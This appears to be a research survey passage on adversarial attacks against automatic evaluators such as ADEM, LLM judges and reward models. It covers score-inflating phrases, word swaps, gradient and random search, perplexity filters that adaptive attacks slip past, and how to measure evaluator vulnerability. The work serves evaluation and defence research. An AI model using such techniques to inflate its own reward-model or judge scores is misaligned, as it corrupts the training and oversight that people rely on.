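Comparing replies in pairs takes more computation than scoring them one at a time. Scoring six replies takes six runs of the judge, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 30. That is practical for a contest with a few finalists, but may not be for reinforcement learning on millions of responses.

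Specialised training may also protect against added phrases. Raina and colleagues searched for phrases that would raise the scores given by UniEval, a purpose-built evaluator, but the phrase meant to raise overall quality lowered the average score for summaries from 0.80 to 0.73. Only the fluency score rose noticeably, from 0.74 to 0.77. However, UniEval withstood just one narrow attack here, and AdvEval's rewritten replies fooled it almost every time.

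### Detecting unnatural text

A judge's operator can also try to filter out attacked replies. Strings of odd words are improbable, so Raina and colleagues measured each reply's perplexity with the language model Mistral:

perplexity = −(1/n) log P(x)

where n is the number of tokens in the reply x and P(x) is the model's probability for it. (Perplexity usually means the exponential of this, but the ranking is the same.) The filter flags any reply above a chosen threshold.

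For the four-word phrase that raised overall quality on TopicalChat, the filter caught 85% of the attacked replies at its best threshold, and 79% of the replies it flagged had been attacked. Raina and colleagues call the results promising, but half of the test replies were attacked, which makes the filter look better than it would in practice. The figures imply that the filter also flagged about 23% of the normal replies. If one reply in a hundred were attacked, checking 10,000 replies would catch 85 attacks and raise about 2,300 false alarms.

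On summaries, the filter was hardly better than flagging every text. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that were correct, was between 70% and 74%, compared with 67% for flagging everything.

A perplexity filter should work better on the meaningless strings from the scrambled generator, which are much stranger than a normal reply with four odd words at the end. It should work worse on swaps that a language model proposes, because those words fit their surroundings, and on responses that repeat the prompt, because they also look normal. An attacker who knows about the filter can also search for text that scores highly and stays under the perplexity threshold. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* found that perplexity checks, instruction filters and content moderation each let many adaptive attacks through, and that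 combining the defences helped but did not solve the problem.

### What does the gradient add?

Raina and colleagues tried gradient search by running GCG on the phrases that their greedy search had found, and the results were mostly worse. On TopicalChat, the average rank of an attacked reply went from 1.07 to 3.56, slightly worse than with no phrase. They concluded that gradient search is less effective than greedy search, but the test doesn't show this, because a phrase with an average rank of 1.07 leaves GCG almost no room for improvement. A fair comparison would start both searches from the same random words and give them the same amount of computation.

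Tamber and colleagues provide a better comparison, in which the gradient helped a lot against the retriever, somewhat against the reranker and hardly at all against the reward model. The generators that succeeded against the largest reward models never used the target's gradient, so a strong attack on a modern evaluator does not require it. The gradient does shorten some searches, and a developer can use it to produce good examples for adversarial training without giving anyone else access.

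Attacks without gradients still need many scores. With 256 candidates per step, the language-model swap attack on the reward model used about 12,000 scores per response on average. The scrambled generator trained on 10,000 prompts with eight responses each, so one pass through the set takes 80,000 scores. Anyone who has downloaded the evaluator can compute that many. For reward models, publishing the parameters probably matters more because it allows unlimited scoring than because it exposes the gradient. Strict query limits on a private evaluator would stop both attacks, but they would not stop a phrase learned on a public judge and then used on the private one, such as the phrase that transferred from FlanT5 to GPT-3.5.

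## How should an evaluator's vulnerability be measured?

Researchers have reported the results of these attacks in at least seven ways, two of which can give opposite impressions of the same evaluator. In the table, s is the evaluator's score for the original reply, s′ is its score for the altered or attacked reply, and h′ is a human rating of the attacked reply on the same scale.

| Measure | Rule |
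|---|---|
| Mean shift | Average of s′ − s, sometimes divided by the standard deviation of s |
| Correlation | Correlation between s and s′ across conversations |
| Win rate | Share of conversations in which s′ > s |
| Attack success rate | Share of attempts that produce the wrong verdict the attacker wanted |
| Average rank | 1 + the number of competing replies that outscore the attacked one, averaged |
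| Number of edits | Average number of changes needed before the verdict flips |
| Human gap | Average of s′ − h′ |

### Three measures on the same replies

Sai and colleagues published enough figures on ADEM to compare the first three measures directly.

| Alteration | Mean shift | In standard deviations | Correlation | Win rate | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation removed | +0.10 | +0.3 | 0.55 | 64% | 63% |
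| Words replaced with synonyms | +0.08 | +0.2 | 0.79 | 68% | 65% |
| Words reversed | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.52 | 49% | 50% |
| Random words repeated | −0.05 | −0.1 | 0.91 | 38% | 37% |
| "fantastic! how are you?" | +0.43 | +1.3 | 0.34 | 87% | 84% |

Removing punctuation raises the average score by only 0.3 standard deviations, yet the stripped reply outscores the original in 64% of conversations. The fixed greeting raises the average four times as much and outscores the original in 87% of conversations.

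The three measures are connected. If the changes in score follow a bell curve,

win rate ≈ Φ(mean shift / standard deviation of the changes)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The standard deviation of the changes depends on the correlation: the higher the correlation, the more evenly the alteration moves the scores. For punctuation it is 0.31, and Φ(0.10/0.31) is 63%. Synonyms shift the mean slightly less but win more often, because their changes have a standard deviation of only 0.21.

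Dividing the shift by the standard deviation of the original scores can mislead, because a test set with more varied replies would have a larger standard deviation, making the same shift look smaller. It is better to compare the shift with the gap between the evaluator's scores for good and bad replies. ADEM scored human replies only 0.11 higher on average than a barely trained chatbot's. Stripping the punctuation therefore raises a contestant's score about as much as replacing that chatbot with a person would, and the greeting raises it four times as much.

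The mean shift matters most when a contest ranks chatbots by average score, and the win rate when a program uses the evaluator to pick one of several replies. Only the correlation shows how much reversing the words changes ADEM's scores.

Average rank can be converted to a win rate. If the attacked reply beats each of its n − 1 competitors with probability w, its average rank is 1 + (n − 1)(1 − w). Raina and colleagues achieved an average rank of 1.07 among six replies, so the attacked reply won about 99% of its comparisons. That result is more impressive if the other five replies were good.

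### What the score should have done

ADEM's scores for original and altered replies have a correlation of 0.79 when the alteration substitutes synonyms and 0.91 when it repeats random words. The 0.79 is a good result if the synonyms keep the meaning, since the score should then stay the same. Sai and colleagues count the 0.91 as a failure because repeating random words spoils a reply. A tester therefore has to state in advance how each alteration should affect the score.

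Even then, a high correlation alone does not show that an evaluator is vulnerable. An evaluator that deducted exactly one point for repetition would have a correlation of 1 and would be behaving correctly. ADEM's fault is that its correlation was high and its scores dropped by only 0.05 on average.

Some alterations should leave the score roughly unchanged, such as paraphrasing a sentence or translating it into another language and back, both examples from Mehri and colleagues. Others should lower it, but it isn't always obvious which group an alteration belongs to. In an example from Chen and colleagues, "That's my favorite movie" becomes "That's my favorite dish". The sentiment is still positive, so a sentiment classifier should give the same verdict, but the reply is now irrelevant in a conversation about a film. Sai and colleagues themselves underestimated the damage from cutting replies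 down to nouns, pronouns and verbs.

Checking with people takes fairly few ratings. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about one point, 150 of them are enough to estimate the average to within about 0.16 points.

### Success compared with what?

An attack success rate depends on what counts as a wrong verdict. Tamber and colleagues count a verdict as wrong when a bad response outscores a good one. This rule depends only on the order of the scores, so it works for evaluators with different scales.

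Chen and colleagues compare the evaluator's score e with the rating g of a trusted judge. A reply is overrated if

g < τ₁ and e − g > τ₂

and underrated if

g > τ₁ and g − e > τ₂

where τ₁ separates good replies from bad ones and τ₂ is the smallest gap that counts. This works without a second reply for comparison, but it penalises an evaluator for using its scale differently from the judge. ADEM's usual score of 2.75 is equivalent to 44 on a scale from 0 to 100. If the judge rates a good reply 90, the gap is already 46 before anyone attacks, so with τ₂ set at 40 ADEM would fail on an unaltered reply.

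Something similar may have happened with Baichuan-13B, one of the language models that Chen and colleagues tested as an evaluator. TextFooler, an older attack that substitutes synonyms, produced an overrated reply in 98–100% of cases on all four dialogue datasets, but an underrated one in only 0–21%. An evaluator that gave almost every reply a high score would produce this pattern even if the attack had exploited no particular weakness. Reporting the failure rate before the attack would show whether this was the case.

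Tamber and colleagues avoid the problem by using only prompts for which every reward model they tested had ranked the responses correctly, so the failure rate before the attack is zero. But these are the easier prompts. The good response probably leads by a wider margin than usual, so the attacks might succeed more often on the prompts they left out.

The gap between ADEM's scores and human scores also needs a baseline. For the tweets that the gradient attack found, the gap is 1.72. But if people also rated a random tweet 1.9 and ADEM gave it the usual 2.75, the gap would be 0.85 without any attack.

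### The Evaluator Reliability Error

An earlier measure tests whether an evaluator can handle simple cases. In *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2017), the evaluator is a classifier that decides whether a person or a machine wrote a dialogue, and a chatbot's score is the share of its dialogues that the classifier gets wrong. But a classifier that guesses at random is wrong half the time, so it gives every chatbot 0.5, the same score that a chatbot indistinguishable from a person would get.

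Li and colleagues therefore tested the evaluator itself in four scenarios for which they knew the correct accuracy:

| Labelled as human | Labelled as machine | Correct accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human dialogues | Human dialogues | 50% |
| Machine dialogues | Machine dialogues | 50% |
| Human dialogues | Dialogues of random utterances | 100% |
| Human dialogues | Human dialogues with the reply replaced by the turn after it | 100% |

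The Evaluator Reliability Error, or ERE, is the average distance from these accuracies:

ERE = ¼ (|a₁ − 0.5| + |a₂ − 0.5| + |a₃ − 1| + |a₄ − 1|)

where a₁ to a₄ are the evaluator's accuracies. A perfect evaluator has an ERE of 0.

The measure is more lenient than it looks. When both labels apply to the same kind of dialogue, any classifier will be right about half the time. The first two scenarios therefore add almost nothing to the ERE, and guessing throughout gives an ERE of only 0.25. The four evaluators that Li and colleagues compared scored between 0.152 and 0.232. The worst, a simple classifier based on which words occur, was barely better than guessing. The neural network they chose for their main results had an ERE of 0.193, which implies an average accuracy of about 61% on the last two scenarios.

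The same network correctly classified over 90% of the dialogues from most of the chatbots. It may have learned to recognise patterns in machine-written text without learning much about whether a reply fits the conversation. ERE could not show this directly, because machine dialogues appear only in a scenario that every classifier passes.

Because ERE left out machine replies, Li and colleagues also measured how accurately a classifier could tell a chatbot's replies from random human ones. One chatbot, which picked its words partly at random, fooled the evaluator 37% of the time, while none of the others did so more than 10% of the time. But its success came largely from incoherence, since its replies were also hard to tell from random human replies (68% accuracy, compared with 88–95% for the other chatbots).

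The target of 100% is slightly too strict, since a random utterance or the next turn will sometimes be an acceptable reply. A more serious limitation is that nobody searches for difficult cases, so while a high ERE is enough to reject an evaluator, a low one is little evidence of how it would perform under attack.

### Weak attacks make evaluators look strong

The number of candidate texts the attacker may try (the search budget) can change a result more than the defence does. Tamber and colleagues ran the same random-edit attack with two budgets on two versions of their document retriever, one with ordinary training and one with strong training against random edits.

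| Search | Most candidates scored per attack | Ordinary training | Training against random edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 candidates per step, 128 steps | 8,192 | 72% | 9% |
| 256 candidates per step, 512 steps | 131,072 | 99.7% | 78% |

With the small budget, the defence seems to stop seven out of eight attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but it stops about one in five with the large budget.

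A simple model shows why. If each candidate fools the evaluator with probability p, independently of the others, then n candidates succeed with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose each candidate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of fooling one evaluator and a 1 in 10,000 chance of fooling another. With 400 candidates, the attack succeeds 33% of the time on the first and 4% on the second. With 10,000 candidates the rates are almost 100% and 63%, and with 100,000 both are almost 100%. The second evaluator is ten times as hard to fool per candidate, but the gap in success rates can be large or almost zero, depending on how many candidates the attack tries. Real searches build on their earlier candidates, so the numbers would differ, but the gap would still depend on the number of candidates.

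A very large attack budget can hide a defence's effect. Language-model swaps fooled the retriever 100% of the time with both ordinary training and the combined defences, although the defences raised the average number of edits from 34 to 44. Tamber and colleagues therefore advise against treating a high success rate as proof that a defence is useless.

Counting edits helps, but since each failure counts as 512 edits, the average depends on where the search stops. On the 3-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, random edits succeeded 57% of the time and the average was 347 edits, of which the failures account for 219. With a limit of 1,024, the average could have been as high as 566 for the same model. The median would be more stable, because raising the limit doesn't change it as long as more than half of the attacks succeed within the original limit.

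The number of edits also measures how much of the text has to change, not how much work the attacker does. A random edit may alter one character, while a language-model swap replaces a whole word, and the attacker can score 256 candidates at each step. One of the paper's examples took 4,295 random edits to fool a reward model, so the main test would have recorded it as a failure.

Large budgets are practical for a researcher. The gradient attack on a 3-billion-parameter reward model took about 24 hours for 300 responses on one high-end graphics processor, or roughly five minutes per response.

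### Does agreement with people predict robustness?

Developers would not need to test vulnerability separately if the evaluators that agreed best with people were also the hardest to fool. Vasselli and colleagues measured agreement with people and average failure rate for nine evaluators, eight of which came from pairing four LLM judges with two scoring methods. The correlation between the two measures was −0.56 on DailyDialog and −0.55 on Topical-Chat. Evaluators that agreed better with people therefore tended to fail less often, but nine evaluators are too few to rule out chance.

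The relation reverses when the model stays the same. On DailyDialog, switching from single scores to probability-weighted ones made every one of the four judges agree slightly less with people, and every one became harder to fool. A stronger language model seems to help with both tasks, while the scoring method trades one for the other. (Part of that trade comes from the rule that counts ties as failures.)

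The evaluators in *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems* show no such benefit. In 12 of the 18 combinations of evaluator and dataset, a copy of the context scored higher than the human reply. The average correlation with human ratings was 0.39 in those 12 cases and 0.25 in the other six. Training that rewards overlap with the context probably explains both results.

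Reward models also give mixed results. Random edits fooled the 3-billion-parameter Skywork model 57% of the time, compared with 93% for a model of the same size that Tamber and colleagues trained on far fewer comparisons. But they fooled the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, which has similar training, 84% of the time. Tamber and colleagues' strongest HotFlip training more than halved the success rate of gradient swaps with almost no effect on accuracy, so robustness can improve a great deal without a visible change in agreement with people.

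Agreement with human ratings is a noisy standard. Mehri and colleagues point out that many rating studies are too small and define quality poorly, and that a low correlation may only mean the evaluator and the raters were judging different things. They suggest comparing how people and evaluators rank several replies to the same context. Rankings might well be more reliable, but ranking ordinary replies doesn't test how an evaluator handles the unusual ones an attacker would look for.

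### What a sound white-box test would report

A single success rate is hard to interpret because it depends on how many candidates the attacker scored, so researchers should report how success grows with that number. For ADEM, they would report the best score and the win rate after scoring 1, 10, 400 and 470,000 tweets. Readers could then see how well an attacker with fewer or more resources would do.

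Researchers should also plot the same curve for a random search over the same material. Without it, a reader can't tell whether the score rose because the gradient exposed a weakness or because the attacker tried many texts. The earlier estimate for ADEM suggests that 400 random tweets would have produced most of the increase. The random search should get the same number of scores and preferably the same computing time, since computing gradients also takes time.

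People should rate the attacked replies mixed with the originals and with random replies from the same source, without knowing which is which. The random replies show whether the search made the text worse or the source was poor to begin with. The attack would succeed on a conversation if people prefer the original reply and the evaluator prefers the attacked one. With 250 conversations, the margin of error on the success rate is at most about six percentage points. An LLM judge could screen more cases, but people should check a sample, because the same text may fool both the judge and the evaluator.

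The tester should report results for overrated bad replies and underrated good ones separately. Searching for underrated replies requires several good replies to each conversation. DailyDialog++ has five, so the tester could start simply by measuring how often a random or irrelevant reply scores higher than the lowest-scoring of them. For a stronger search, the tester could paraphrase the good replies to lower their scores, then have people confirm that the paraphrases are still good.

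If the evaluator uses a reference response, the attack should run once with access to the reference and once without. In the second run, the attacker would target an average reference, while the evaluator still scores the result against the true one. The second result is closer to what a contestant could achieve. It is also fairer to compare with the result for a reference-free evaluator, whose attacker never has to guess a hidden input.
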